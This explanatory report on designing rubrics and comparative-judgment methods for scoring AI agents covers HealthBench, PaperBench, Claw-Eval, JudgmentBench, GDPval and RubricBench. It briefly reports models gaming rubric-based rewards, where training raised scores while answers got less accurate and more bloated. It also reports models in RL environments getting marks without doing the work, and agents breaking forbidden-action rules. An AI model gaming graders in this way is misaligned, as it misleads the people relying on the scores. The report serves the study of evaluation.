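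A harmful answer can score below zero, and descriptions of the benchmark differ on how that score counts toward the average. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), negative scores enter the average, and only the average is limited to between 0 and 1. The pseudocode in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) limits each answer's score instead. An agent with one perfect answer and one at −0.4 would average 0.30 by the first method and 0.50 by the second, so the second method hides how bad the worst answers are. The first description is probably right, since Flathers and colleagues followed it and came within 0.003 of a score that OpenAI had published. In 2025 GPT-4.1 scored 0.48 on the benchmark and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.16, though both models are now long out of date.

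*PaperBench*, also from OpenAI, tests whether agents can reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers without seeing the original code. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) wrote each paper's rubric with one of its authors, which took several weeks per paper. They arranged the requirements in a tree and kept dividing them until an expert could check each piece in under 15 minutes, ending up with 8,316 yes-or-no criteria. Each item has a weight relative to the others in its branch, and a branch's score is the weighted average of the items directly below it. If a branch has a third of the total weight and a criterion has half the weight within that branch, the criterion counts for a sixth of the score.

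People often give a topic too much weight by accident when they add criteria to a flat list. If someone adds ten small criteria about invoices, for example, invoices come to dominate the score. In a tree, the new criteria only divide the share that the invoice branch already had.

PaperBench also gives partial credit. Some criteria test whether the agent wrote the right code, others whether the code ran, and others whether the results match the paper. The goal is to match the results, but an agent that wrote sound code and failed to run it still earns some credit. In the results from the benchmark's release in April 2025, which are now only of historical interest, the best agent scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, the best of three attempts by doctoral-level researchers reached 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's o1 model.

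Claw-Eval mixes code checks with judged criteria. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, describe 300 tasks, from office workflows to video editing and professional consultations, with 2,159 rubric items, or about seven per task. Code checks such things as file contents and forbidden actions, while a judge model assesses such things as the quality of the writing. The parts combine as

score = safety × (α × completion + β × robustness)

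where α and β add up to 1, and robustness is the share of tools that the agent got working again after deliberately injected errors. Safety is a gate. It drops to zero, and takes the whole score with it, if the agent breaks any of the 125 rules about forbidden actions that apply across 86 of the tasks. A trial passes if it scores above 0.75. That number is arbitrary, but moving it anywhere between 0.70 and 0.80 barely changed the ranking of the 14 models tested.

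Ye and colleagues also tried replacing the code checks with a single judge model that could read the full transcript and the grader's source code. It missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the code had found. Giving it the server logs as well did not help, and it added two false alarms. The comparison cannot show what the code misses, because all 27 are violations that the code caught. It does suggest using code for a gate wherever code can recognise the fault.

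### Good answers that the list did not foresee

Under this rubric, a briefing that recommends a way to leave the supply contract early, as in the earlier example, gets no points for that recommendation. If it leaves out the price-rise clause because the company would have left the contract before prices rise, it also loses 5 points. It may be the most useful briefing of all, but it scores 0.67, the same as one that carelessly missed the clause.

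*SLR-Eval* (2026) offers a partial remedy. Its 58 tasks come from seven open-source software projects, including Linux and Kubernetes. An agent reads an early design proposal and lists its flaws and the changes that would fix them. The rubrics contain 1,726 criteria, drawn from the public discussions in which the projects' own experts reviewed the same proposals. Each criterion scores +1 if the agent makes the experts' point, 0 if it does not, and −1 if it contradicts them. A weighted tree like PaperBench's then combines the scores. Points that match no criterion are left unscored, because they may be valid objections that the experts never raised.

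The penalty is meant to discourage guessing. Without it, an agent could list every flaw it could think of and earn points for the ones that happened to be right. Grok 4.6, at its high effort setting, contradicted the experts 2.1 times per task, and the penalty lowered its score from 0.304 to 0.223. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score, 0.447, and contradicted the experts 1.2 times per task.

An agent neither loses nor gains marks for a point left unjudged. An agent with ten excellent objections that the experts missed would score zero if it made none of theirs. All the agents failed the same 35.6% of the criteria, and the scores alone cannot show how much of this is due to weakness in the agents and how much to which problems one group of reviewers happened to raise. Penalizing an agent also means assuming that the experts' final design was right, so an agent that argues for a different workable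 design can lose marks for it.

Under German law on professional exams, an examiner may not mark a defensible and consistently argued solution wrong. Nagl draws two lessons for rubrics. First, criteria should credit the argument rather than the conclusion, which would let the contract briefing recommend either renewal or departure. Second, if a defensible decision makes later steps unnecessary, the rubric needs a separate path for it. Suppose question A carries 4 points and step B carries 6, and a candidate answers A in a way that properly rules out B. Scoring out of 10 limits a correct answer to 4 points, while scoring out of 4 gives full marks for much less work. Someone has to decide what would count as comparable work on the shorter path. Nagl thinks answers that take an unforeseen path should go to the examiner.

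### Criteria that presuppose one another

Adding up points counts each criterion separately, but the value of meeting one criterion often depends on whether others are met. The briefing that left out the price-rise clause still earned 3 points for a recommendation that follows from the evidence. If the clause allows steep increases, recommending renewal without considering it is not very useful, however well the recommendation fits the rest of the briefing.

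In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that 92% of HealthBench's rubrics contain at least one dependency between criteria. Some criteria have prerequisites. For example, an answer should get credit for using evidence only if its facts are right. Others apply only under a condition, such as a penalty for leaving out a warning, which makes sense only if the answer gives medical advice. Two annotators checked 180 of the dependencies the method found across three benchmarks and accepted 91.7% of them. They did not look for dependencies it had missed.

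When a prerequisite fails, their method keeps 60% of a criterion's points if the prerequisite is weak, 20% if it is strong, and none if the criterion did not apply in the first place. If the price-rise clause is a strong prerequisite for the recommendation, the briefing that omits the clause earns 0.6 points for its recommendation instead of 3. Its score falls from 0.67 to 7.6/15 = 0.51, below the 0.60 of the briefing with the invented term. But if that other briefing's recommendation relies on the invented right to cancel, the same discount lowers its score to 0.44, which puts it back below the briefing that omits the clause.

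Lv and colleagues used their scores as rewards to train two small language models. One of them averaged 66.4 across three benchmarks when trained with plain addition, 72.6 with partial discounts, and 64.0 with strict gating, where a failed prerequisite cancels all the dependent points. The researchers suggest that strict gating did worst because the judge model wrongly failed some prerequisites, which cancelled points that the answer deserved. Because this result comes from training with an error-prone judge, it is weak evidence about prerequisites that code can check. A simpler remedy is to write the condition into the criterion, for example "makes a recommendation that takes the price-rise clause into account". In their experiment, this produced a little over half of the improvement that partial discounts did.

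Criteria can depend on one another without causing a problem. PaperBench's criteria for code, execution and results build on one another, but an agent that completes only the early steps has made progress and should get credit for it. Dependence causes a problem when a response gets credit for a later step without the earlier one that gives it value.

A rubric can also deduct points twice for one mistake. If an agent misreads the notice deadline and then builds a negotiating timetable around the wrong date, it may lose points on two criteria. German exam law forbids counting such a *follow-on error* twice, and Nagl would have graders judge later steps against the candidate's own earlier decision. That suits an exam, which measures ability. But the head of purchasing cannot use a timetable built on the wrong date, so a company might reasonably deduct points for both the misreading and the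 timetable.

### Good work and excellent work

Two briefings can both earn 15 out of 15 on yes-or-no criteria. One states the deadline, quotes the price-rise clause and recommends renewal for a plausible reason. The other applies the clause to two years of invoices, finds that the increases would wipe out the discount for renewing, and spends its two pages on that one issue. Most buyers would much prefer the second. Yes-or-no criteria work well for checking whether necessary parts are missing, which is the usual difference between poor and adequate work. Excellent work differs from adequate work more in how well the parts fit together, what the author emphasized and what the author left out.

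Typical rubrics add to the problem by mostly rewarding what an answer contains. Mahmoud and colleagues classified the criteria in one large collection and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Only 8.6% depended on checking that a statement was true or that a fault was absent. In HealthBench, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%. It is much easier to list what an answer should contain than to list all the ways it could be bloated, misleading or beside the point.

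They then trained a small model on medical questions, using such rubrics as the reward. When three leading models judged the answers with the rubrics, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, completeness had risen by 1.07, while factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. The effect is probably weaker when the agent being scored was not trained on the rubric, because training drives a model towards whatever earns points. Also, all the judges were language models. Still, the result suggests that a higher rubric score can go with a worse answer.

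Evaluators can add harder criteria. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) recommends criteria on how the parts of an answer support each other, not only checks of "whether A is mentioned". In *RubricHub* (2026), a model compares two answers and writes stricter criteria that the better one should pass and the worse one fail. This requires someone to know already which answer is better, so the new criteria record an existing preference. (In *JudgmentBench*, lawyers' choices between pairs of outputs recovered the intended order of quality far better than their rubric scores did.) A harder criterion also rewards one kind of excellence. For example, requiring a calculation of the cost of price rises would help the briefing that used the invoices, but not an equally good one that found the early exit.

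Finer scales are another option, though the gain can be smaller than it looks. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) replaced a vague five-point rubric for role-play with new criteria on a ten-point scale. The gap between two models grew from 1.3 points to 3.0, but only from 26% to 30% of the scale.

Sometimes rubric scores do not separate the best models. Flathers and colleagues found that the top five of 20 models were statistically tied on HealthBench's 610 mental-health conversations, with scores from 0.610 to 0.627. These models still missed more than a third of the available points, so they were not tied because they had reached the maximum score. They may be equally good at handling these conversations, or they may differ in ways that the physicians' criteria do not cover.

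## Itemised criteria compared with expert preference between outputs

When a buyer prefers one of two briefings that both scored 15 out of 15, evaluators can ask her why and add her answer to the rubric. This works only if she can point to something definite that also applies to other briefings, such as the calculation that applied the price-rise clause to the invoices. Sometimes she can only say that one briefing is better, or her reason applies to no other briefing. Some educational assessment researchers think that experts often can't turn their judgments into reusable criteria, and that a list of criteria can never fully replace those judgments. The main alternative is *comparative judgment*, in which experts choose the better of two outputs instead of scoring each one.

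### The case against preset criteria

*Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (Sadler, 2009) examines how university teachers grade essays, designs and other work that has no single right answer. In theory, teachers mark each criterion separately and add up the marks, but many academics said in conversation that they form a view of the whole work as they read. If the total disagrees with that view, they adjust the marks on the criteria until it matches. The two can disagree because a brilliant essay may not be outstanding on every criterion, and a mediocre one may do well on all of them.

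Sadler blames the method. Published lists for written work usually have 6 to 12 criteria, but Sadler once collected more than 50 from such lists and still did not have them all. Any list is therefore a sample and will leave out important qualities of some works. Other qualities may be impossible to put into words, because people learn to recognise them only through experience. Adding up marks also ignores how qualities combine. Six criteria form 15 pairs and more than 40 larger combinations, and any of these could matter to an expert.

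The sampling argument is weaker against the rubrics that evaluators write for agents, because a list of 128 criteria for one merger model leaves out much less than a list of ten for every essay. Sadler argues that longer lists do not help, because the more finely one divides a judgment, the harder it is to put back together. But evaluators can also write down some of the connections, for example in a criterion that requires the recommendation to take the price-rise clause into account. Only qualities that nobody can put into words would show that a complete list is impossible, and Sadler relies on the philosophical literature about tacit knowledge for these, rather than on examples from grading.

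Sadler also suggests a strict test for a list of criteria. The list passes if nobody can find outstanding work that does not excel on every criterion, or work that is strong on every criterion but not good. The contract rubric fails this test because an ordinary briefing can earn full marks.

This test depends on someone being able to recognise good work without the list, and Sadler concedes that no independent method exists for checking such a judgment. Overall impressions also have well-known faults: markers are harsher on a middling essay after a run of excellent ones, become more lenient or severe over a long session, and are influenced by what they know about the student. In some other fields, formulas have predicted outcomes at least as well as experts. Sadler doubts that this applies to grading, because those formulas could be checked against something external, such as the result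 of a scan. Much of the work that agents do also lacks such a check. For example, a company may regret renewing a contract for reasons unrelated to the briefing.

### Comparing instead of scoring

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone argued in 1927 that people are more reliable at comparing two things than at giving one thing an absolute value. A buyer who is unsure whether to give a briefing 6 or 8 out of 10 may easily judge it better than another.

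Alastair Pollitt proposed comparing students' work as an alternative to marking exams in 2004. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement*, give the argument that adding up many "micro-judgements" tends to make marks more consistent but worse at measuring the right thing. They had 23 teachers and examiners compare pairs from a set of 564 geography essays, with software using earlier results to choose the most informative pairs. Whitehouse and Pollitt report a reliability of 0.97 for the resulting ranking, where 1 is perfect. That figure may be too high, because choosing pairs this way can inflate the statistic. Vitello and Bramley (2017) examined this effect in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*. The geography study also found evidence that judges need to be teaching at the level they are judging, so comparison still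 depends on finding the right experts.

Turning choices into a ranking takes a statistical model. The usual one, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each output a strength *s* and assumes that

probability that output 1 beats output 2 = *s*₁ / (*s*₁ + *s*₂)

If one briefing beats another in three comparisons out of four, its strength is three times the other's. Software finds the strengths that best fit all the experts' choices, so the experts don't need to compare every pair.

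### Reasons and reuse

Unlike a bare preference, a rubric records which criteria an output met. If an agent's briefings score 0.67 on the contract rubric, its developers can see from the individual criteria that the agent keeps leaving out the price-rise clause. Losing most comparisons would tell them only that buyers preferred other briefings.

British universities adopted explicit criteria for similar reasons. Bloxham, in *Mark My Words*, quotes a national code of practice that called for clear and accessible guidance on assessment, to limit inconsistent marking and the impression of unfairness. For Nagl, the main advantage of grading with a rubric is that other people can check the standard, how the grader applied it to a particular answer, and the final decision. German law entitles exam candidates to the essential reasons for their grade, and saying that another candidate's answer was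 better would hardly count as one.

A team can also reuse a rubric with a judge model with little extra work, whereas experts must spend more time comparing outputs for each new agent. But these advantages are much less useful if good work doesn't score higher than poor work on the rubric.

### The JudgmentBench experiment

*JudgmentBench*, published in May 2026 by researchers at Stanford University, the data company Snorkel AI and the legal AI company Harvey, compared the two methods directly. Practising attorneys used both to grade answers to 30 legal tasks. The tasks and their expert-written rubrics, which had 2 to 26 criteria each, came from Harvey's own benchmark.

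To compare the methods fairly, the researchers needed answers whose quality they knew without using either method. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three levels by telling it to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" on six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance. An attorney with more than 30 years of experience considered the differences in quality realistic. The model wrote 50 answers per level for each task, so different attorneys usually saw different answers.

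The 51 attorneys, who had a median of ten years' experience, alternated between the methods from task to task. On a rubric task, an attorney scored three answers, one from each level. On a comparison task, the attorney chose the better answer in each of the three possible pairs, with no ties allowed. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences.

The researchers measured success in two ways. The *win rate* is the share of pairs in which the answer from the higher level won or had the higher rubric score, with equal scores counting as half. Guessing would give about 0.5. The *rank correlation* compares the intended order of the three levels with the order obtained by pooling all the attorneys' judgments on a task. It is 1 if the two orders match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

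| | Rubric | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Attorneys, rank correlation | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Attorneys, win rate | 0.542 | 0.669 |
| Attorneys, median minutes per judgment | 4.73 | 1.92 |
| GPT-5.4, rank correlation | −0.250 | 0.421 |
| GPT-5.4, win rate | 0.427 | 0.599 |

Comparison did better than the rubric on both measures and took about 40% as long. But it can take longer when there are more outputs. Three answers need three scores or three comparisons, while ten answers need ten scores or, if the attorneys compare every pair, 45 comparisons. At the median speeds, ten answers would take 47 minutes to score with the rubric and 86 minutes to compare.

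Comparison also beat the rubric for all eight judge models the researchers tested. When GPT-5.4 used the rubric, better answers earned more positive points (9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 across the three levels) but also had larger deductions (1.9, 2.3 and 3.0), so the best answers had the lowest net score. Without the deductions, GPT-5.4 scored the excellent level above the intermediate one on 83% of tasks instead of 37%.

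Penalties made little difference to the attorneys' scores. The main problem with the scores seems to have been that most criteria did not distinguish between the levels. Two answers from different levels earned the same number of points on the same criterion about three quarters of the time.

### Why the two measures differ so much

The methods differ by 0.758 on rank correlation but only 0.127 on win rate. The win rate measures individual judgments, and an attorney comparing two answers chose the one from the higher level only about two times in three. Pooling the judgments to calculate the rank correlation cancels out individual mistakes, as long as most people favor the higher-level answer.

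On average, 17 attorneys compared each pair of levels on each task. If each independently had a two-thirds chance of choosing the better level, the majority would be right about 92% of the time, compared with about 64% if each had a 54% chance, as with the rubric. The actual results were similar. Pooled comparisons ordered the two levels correctly on 83% to 97% of tasks, depending on the pair, and pooled rubric scores on 53% to 60%. The rank correlation exaggerates this difference because there are only three levels, so swapping two neighbouring levels cuts a task's correlation from 1 to 0.5, and reversing all three makes it −1.

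Rank correlation is therefore the more useful measure for a benchmark builder who can pool many experts. If one head of purchasing is choosing between two briefings, the win rate is more useful, and on that measure comparison has a modest advantage. Adding graders also helps comparison more reliably than it helps a rubric, because more graders make a rubric's scores more precise but don't fix criteria that reward the wrong things.

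*Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* (2018), a study of 150 school essays, raises the possibility that comparison succeeds in exams simply because each essay gets more judgments. That cannot explain much of the result in *JudgmentBench*, where the two methods had almost the same number of judgments per task.

### Length and other objections

Longer answers may have won partly because they were longer. Excellent answers were typically twice as long as intermediate ones, and a judge who always picked the longer answer would have matched the intended order 99.3% of the time. To measure the effect, the researchers had 12 of the attorneys redo 300 of their earlier comparisons. The researchers kept each excellent answer but replaced the lower-level answer with a new one from the same level. The new answer was longer than the excellent one by about as much as the original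 had been shorter. The excellent answers' win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

Suppose that length adds *L* to the excellent answer's chance of winning when it is the longer one and takes away the same amount when it is the shorter one, while everything else about it adds *Q*. Then

win rate before = 0.5 + *Q* + *L*

win rate after = 0.5 + *Q* − *L*

This gives *L* = 13.3 points and *Q* = 7.0 points. Length accounts for about two thirds of the original advantage over guessing, and with answers of equal length the excellent one would win 57% of the time. The estimate is imprecise, and it does not prove that the attorneys were biased. A longer legal answer may cover more exceptions, and the new answers may have improved as they got longer. The follow-up did not repeat the rubric scoring, so nobody knows how much of comparison's lead over the rubric would remain if the answers were equally long.

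Length also makes the judge models' results hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the higher level in 89% of its comparisons, far more often than the attorneys did, but a model could do that on this test just by comparing word counts.

Nagl, whose own work is on rubric judges, raised further objections in October 2026. Because the quality levels came from prompts, all six qualities rose and fell together. Real answers are more uneven. One may handle the deadline well but miss the price-rise clause, while another does the opposite, and rubrics are meant to record such differences. Nagl also pointed out that nobody had validated these rubrics against graded answers beforehand, so their poor results may be weak evidence about good rubrics.

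The researchers have since tested uneven answers, for example ones written to instructions that asked for excellent precision but only intermediate completeness. GPT-5.4 still did better with comparison, with a win rate of 0.58 against 0.45. This partly answers Nagl, but no attorneys graded the uneven answers. The researchers also checked five of the rubrics and found that 80% of the criteria concerned one of the six qualities, mostly completeness. These rubrics may therefore have had few criteria for judgment and nuance, which a different list might have covered.

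Attorneys with 20 or more years of experience chose the higher level in only 55.7% of comparisons, while those with three years or less did so in 74.6%. This also complicates the idea that comparison draws on knowledge experts cannot put into words, since the most experienced attorneys should then benefit most from comparing. The senior group had only seven attorneys and the junior group three, so the difference could be chance. It could also mean that senior attorneys care less about length or disagree with the intended order. Either way, the result fits better with Thurstone's simpler explanation that comparing is easier than scoring.

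### Giving the rubric to a pairwise judge

A judge can combine comparison with a rubric by reading the criteria before choosing between two answers. In *Grading Machines*, Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues (2026) had language models grade exams from four courses at leading American law schools. According to Nagl's review of the study, the correlations between the models' grades and the professor's ranged from 0.78 to 0.93 when the models had the professor's detailed rubric, and from 0.66 to 0.80 with a bare prompt. Having the model use the rubric to compare pairs of answers worked as well as ordinary rubric grading, but no better.

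This suggests that a good list of criteria can matter more than whether the judge scores or compares. But the study checked results against the professor's own grades, which presumably reflected the professor's own rubric, so it may have favoured rubrics. *JudgmentBench* may have favoured comparison, because it checked results against an overall level of quality that shows in an answer's length and style. *JudgmentBench* acknowledges that each method is in effect a definition of quality, so neither can be a neutral test of the other.

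### What a ranking cannot supply

In the Bradley–Terry model, doubling every output's strength leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the strengths only describe how outputs compare with one another. If every agent's briefing gives the wrong deadline, one of them will still rank first. A company deciding whether to let an agent write its contract briefings cannot learn from the ranking whether the best briefing is good enough.

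The team usually solves this by adding an anchor, which is a briefing that the head of purchasing considers only just acceptable. An agent passes if its work usually beats the anchor. This gives the ranking a pass mark, but someone entitled to judge still has to choose the anchor. Unlike a gate, an anchor also doesn't automatically fail a briefing for one serious error. A well-written briefing that invents a right to cancel might beat the anchor in most comparisons if the judges don't notice the invention.

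Comparing outputs does not give a team criteria it can reuse. Experts can explain their choices, and the team can look for patterns in the explanations, but turning those patterns into criteria means writing a rubric. Nagl sees a possible compromise in comparing each answer with fixed anchors and giving a reason for each criterion, though nobody has yet tested this on legal answers.

### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a large OpenAI evaluation based on expert comparison, contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including nursing, law and film editing. Professionals based the tasks on their own work, and a task would take an expert seven hours on average. For a public subset of 220 tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared deliverables without being told whether a model or a human expert had produced each one.

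Experts compare each model's work with a human expert's deliverable, so the result has a meaning beyond ranking the models. In the 2025 tests, experts rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the human expert's 47.6% of the time. Models have improved greatly since. This result does not establish that either piece of work was good enough to use. The graders also wrote down their reasons, which showed, for example, that Gemini and Grok models most often lost because they had not followed instructions. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, compared with two minutes in *JudgmentBench*, whose attorneys had instructions to spend no more than 20 minutes.

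OpenAI therefore also built an automated grader. According to the latest version of the paper, from 2026, the grader is a model that compares two deliverables using a rubric. Experts write the rubrics, a model helps refine them, and an expert checks every revision. So even an evaluation designed around preferences needed written criteria once a model made the comparisons.

Patwardhan and colleagues score each verdict as 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if it prefers the human's and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two verdicts is 1 minus the difference between them. Average agreement is 65.7% between the automated grader and human experts, and 70.8% among the experts, almost the same as in the first version. The two figures are close, but neither is high, since a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. Comparing outputs makes judging easier, but much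 of the disagreement among experts remains.

The automated grader, which is based on GPT-5, agrees less with experts when it grades the work of OpenAI's stronger models, perhaps because models tend to favour their own output. It also cannot reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, such as those that need internet access or a programming language other than Python. OpenAI still recommends using human experts for grading.

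The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs a version of GDPval in which judge models, rather than human experts, compare the agents' work. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the firm moved in June 2026 from a single judge to a rotating panel of three, and it now sets the scale so that the human experts' work scores about 1,000. A score above 1,000 means that the judge models usually prefer the agent's work to the experts' work, which is a weaker claim than saying that other professionals prefer it.

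GDPval is less informative about standards that experts cannot put into words. Its first version leaves out tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge, and its instructions give the agent the full context, which workers often have to find out for themselves. A task that depended on the head of purchasing's unwritten plan to close the laboratory would qualify only if the instructions included that plan.

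## What can be bought or generated and what cannot

Suppliers sell or give away nearly every part of an agent evaluation, and a language model can draft a rubric from the instructions. If these products were good enough, the head of purchasing could skip most of the work of defining a good contract briefing. According to the bottleneck argument, she can't, because part of the standard is private to her company. That may be true of some products and not others, since they differ in how far they determine which outputs are acceptable.

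### What is on offer

| Product | What it settles | What it leaves to the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | How to run and record trials | The whole standard |
| Environment with a grader | Which end states count as success in the supplier's version of the work | Whether that version resembles the buyer's own work |
| Public benchmark | Pass marks for someone else's tasks | Whether success on those tasks carries over |
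| Ready-made metric | Whether an output is, say, coherent | Almost everything specific to the task |
| Expert labour | Requirements that a profession shares | The company's plans, priorities and tolerance for risk |
| Finished rubric | One list of criteria with weights | Whether the list fits, and what it lacks |

A *harness*, the software that runs trials and records them, is the easiest part to get. Related products such as LangSmith and LangFuse log what an agent did at each step. Yehudai, Eden and Shmueli-Scheuer (2026), in *Agentic CLEAR*, consider their evaluation features limited. These mostly add up basic measurements or have a judge model mark the whole transcript with a single prompt, so developers still have to read many transcripts to find out what keeps going wrong. (The three work at IBM Research, which gives away a tool of its own for this.)

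An *environment* adds the documents and applications the agent works with, and usually a grader. Public benchmarks also add pass marks, but for other people's tasks. An airline that chooses an agent by its tau-bench score learns how well the agent applies the benchmark's ticket rules, which may differ from the airline's own.

### Generic metrics

Many evaluation libraries include scores for qualities such as helpfulness and coherence, which a team can use without writing any criteria. Husain and Shankar advise against relying on these scores. hamel.dev's *Q* (2025), an entry from their frequently asked questions, explains that they measure abstract qualities that may not matter for a particular use, and quotes an instructor who warns of "an illusion of confidence that is unjustified".

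A fluent, well-organised briefing could easily score high on helpfulness and coherence even if it put the notice deadline a month too late, an error that would leave the company stuck with its supplier for another three years. The team also has no say in what "helpful" means, because the people who wrote the metric and trained the judge model have already decided.

*The Revenge of the Data Scientist* (Husain, 2026) lists generic metrics as the first pitfall. Husain recommends that teams look at their data, find out what is breaking and measure that. The FAQ allows generic metrics only for exploration. For example, a team could sort 500 briefings by coherence score and read the worst 20 without reporting the score.

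This advice comes from experience with clients and students, not from an experiment, but some research supports it. Chen and colleagues describe a study that compared the qualities in a rubric with conversion rates, roughly the share of customers who go on to buy. Some qualities correlated closely with conversion and others hardly at all, and including the uninformative ones made the total score a worse predictor. High agreement between graders would not have revealed this problem.

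Husain and Shankar also have a commercial interest in companies learning to do this work themselves. The FAQ grew out of their paid course on evaluation (Willison, 2025), and the introduction to *Building eval systems that improve your AI product* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) advertises that course as number one in sales.

### How laboratories buy environments and expertise

AI laboratories are the main customers for environments, which they use for reinforcement learning. In this form of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it gets. Çelebi's *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (2025) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were investing in environments by September 2025. TBPN Digest's *Prime Intellect launches RL environment hub to make reinforcement learning accessible* (2025) reports that the start-up Prime Intellect opened a hub in August 2025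 to make this kind of training available outside the largest laboratories. Training environments need graders, as evaluations do, so this market gives some idea of how much of a standard of correctness one company can sell to another.

The nearest thing to first-hand evidence is *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, for which Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at laboratories and at start-ups that build environments. The first environments were for mathematics and coding, but demand is now growing for office work such as filing reports and editing spreadsheets. The interviewees worried mostly about quality. Models find ways to get marks without doing the work, and preventing this takes many rounds of revision, so even a laboratory that buys a grader has to expect it to need repairs. It is also hard to maintain standards while managing a growing number of people who write tasks.

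Estimates of spending on environments vary widely. Barber and Denain cite a press report from September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, puts the company's spending with suppliers of coding and computer-use environments in the tens of millions of dollars a year. Both figures could be right, since the first was a plan under discussion and the second is an outsider's estimate for part of the market.

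Suppliers' accounts are useful mainly because they show what suppliers choose to charge for. Invisible Technologies' *Why frontier labs outsource RL environments* says the value lies in the company's network of experts and the process that connects them to the work, rather than in algorithms or infrastructure. It adds that exclusive environments cost four to five times as much as ones that competitors can license. Prolific's *RL environments for agentic AI* calls the grader the part most teams underinvest in. Both companies supply human expertise, so they gain if buyers believe these claims, but the claims also agree with what Barber and Denain heard.

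If several laboratories can license the same fund-accounting environment, its grader can't contain any one buyer's private requirements. That suits a laboratory that wants a model to be good at fund accounting in general. But a company that wants to know whether an agent can write its own briefings needs a grader that includes its requirements, and the laboratories' spending is weak evidence that anyone can sell it one.

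The best evidence on rubrics is in the laboratories' published benchmarks. Many physicians could have written HealthBench's criteria, because the task required knowing a profession's standards. For PaperBench, OpenAI turned to the papers' own authors, who had decided what their experiments were for.

### The suppliers' best case

Professions have shared standards, but people who know those standards well are scarce. The two bankers who marked the same deliverables against detailed criteria mostly agreed, although neither was the client. A company that renews one supply contract every three years may have nobody who could write even the obvious criteria.

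An outside supplier could have written most of the contract rubric, since any experienced buyer would require the right deadline, an accurate account of the price-rise clause and no invented terms. But the supplier would not know that the company plans to close the laboratory, or whether a lawyer checks the terms before anyone signs. Without knowing about the lawyer, it could not tell whether an invented term should be an automatic fail.

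How well a bought rubric works depends on how much of the standard is shared rather than private, which varies by task. For a merger model, nearly all of the standard may be shared. The harder case is when the private part is small but decisive, because one missing pass/fail requirement can matter more than twenty correct criteria.

### The CARMO theorem

Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, offer a mathematical argument against using one fixed list of criteria for everything. Let *c*₁ to *c*ₙ be the marks an output gets on *n* criteria, and let *R* be its true value to whoever wants it. A rubric that adds up weighted marks gives the score

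score = α₁*c*₁ + … + αₙ*c*ₙ + β

According to the theorem, for any finite list of criteria there is some *R* that varies from output to output but has zero correlation with this score, whatever the weights. Such a rubric can then do no better than predict the average value of *R* for every output.

In the proof, each criterion is a direction in a space with one dimension for each independent way outputs can vary. A list of *n* criteria covers at most *n* of those dimensions, so if the space has more, there is always an *R* at right angles to all the criteria.

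Suppose a rubric for the briefing has only two criteria, the deadline (*D*) and the price-rise clause (*P*). Each is scored +1 if right and −1 if wrong, and all four combinations of scores are equally common. Let *R* = *D* × *P*.

| Deadline (*D*) | Clause (*P*) | Value (*R*) |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 |

Among briefings with the right deadline, the average value is 0, and it is also 0 among those with the wrong one. The same goes for the clause. If the score is *aD* + *bP* + *k*, its average squared error is

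1 + *a*² + *b*² + *k*²

which is smallest when *a*, *b* and *k* are all zero, in other words when the rubric ignores both criteria.

The example also shows how little the theorem proves about real rubrics. Under this *R*, a briefing with both facts wrong is worth as much as one with both right, and no head of purchasing wants that. The theorem proves that such an objective exists, but not that anyone has it. Real objectives overlap heavily with obvious criteria, because nearly everyone who reads a contract briefing wants the deadline to be correct. Gupta and colleagues present the result as insight into how fixed criteria can fail, not as a refutation of how they perform in practice.

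It also applies only to weighted sums. In the example, a rule based on the combination of the two marks would predict *R* perfectly.

Gupta and colleagues use the theorem to argue for their own method, in which a model writes new criteria for each request. But the theorem also counts against that method. Once the model and its prompt are fixed, the total score it gives each output can be treated as a list with a single criterion, and some objective will be uncorrelated with that score. Writing new criteria for each request may well work better, but experiments would have to show that.

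Chen and colleagues conclude in their survey that as tasks become more diverse, the probability that a fixed rubric stays aligned with the true objective approaches zero, however carefully someone designs the rubric. This goes beyond the result, because the proof contains no such probabilities. To get them, one would have to know which objectives people have and how common each one is.

### RubricBench

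*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can write the criteria itself. It used 1,147 pairs of answers to requests about coding, science, safety and general matters, with a record of which answer people preferred. Judge models had to pick the preferred answer under three conditions: with no rubric, with a rubric that a model had written from the request, and with a rubric that people had written from the request. The human rubrics were short, mostly four to six yes-or-no criteria. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for four of the seven judges.

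| Judge model | No rubric | Model's rubric | Human rubric | Gap between the rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 | 28.3 |
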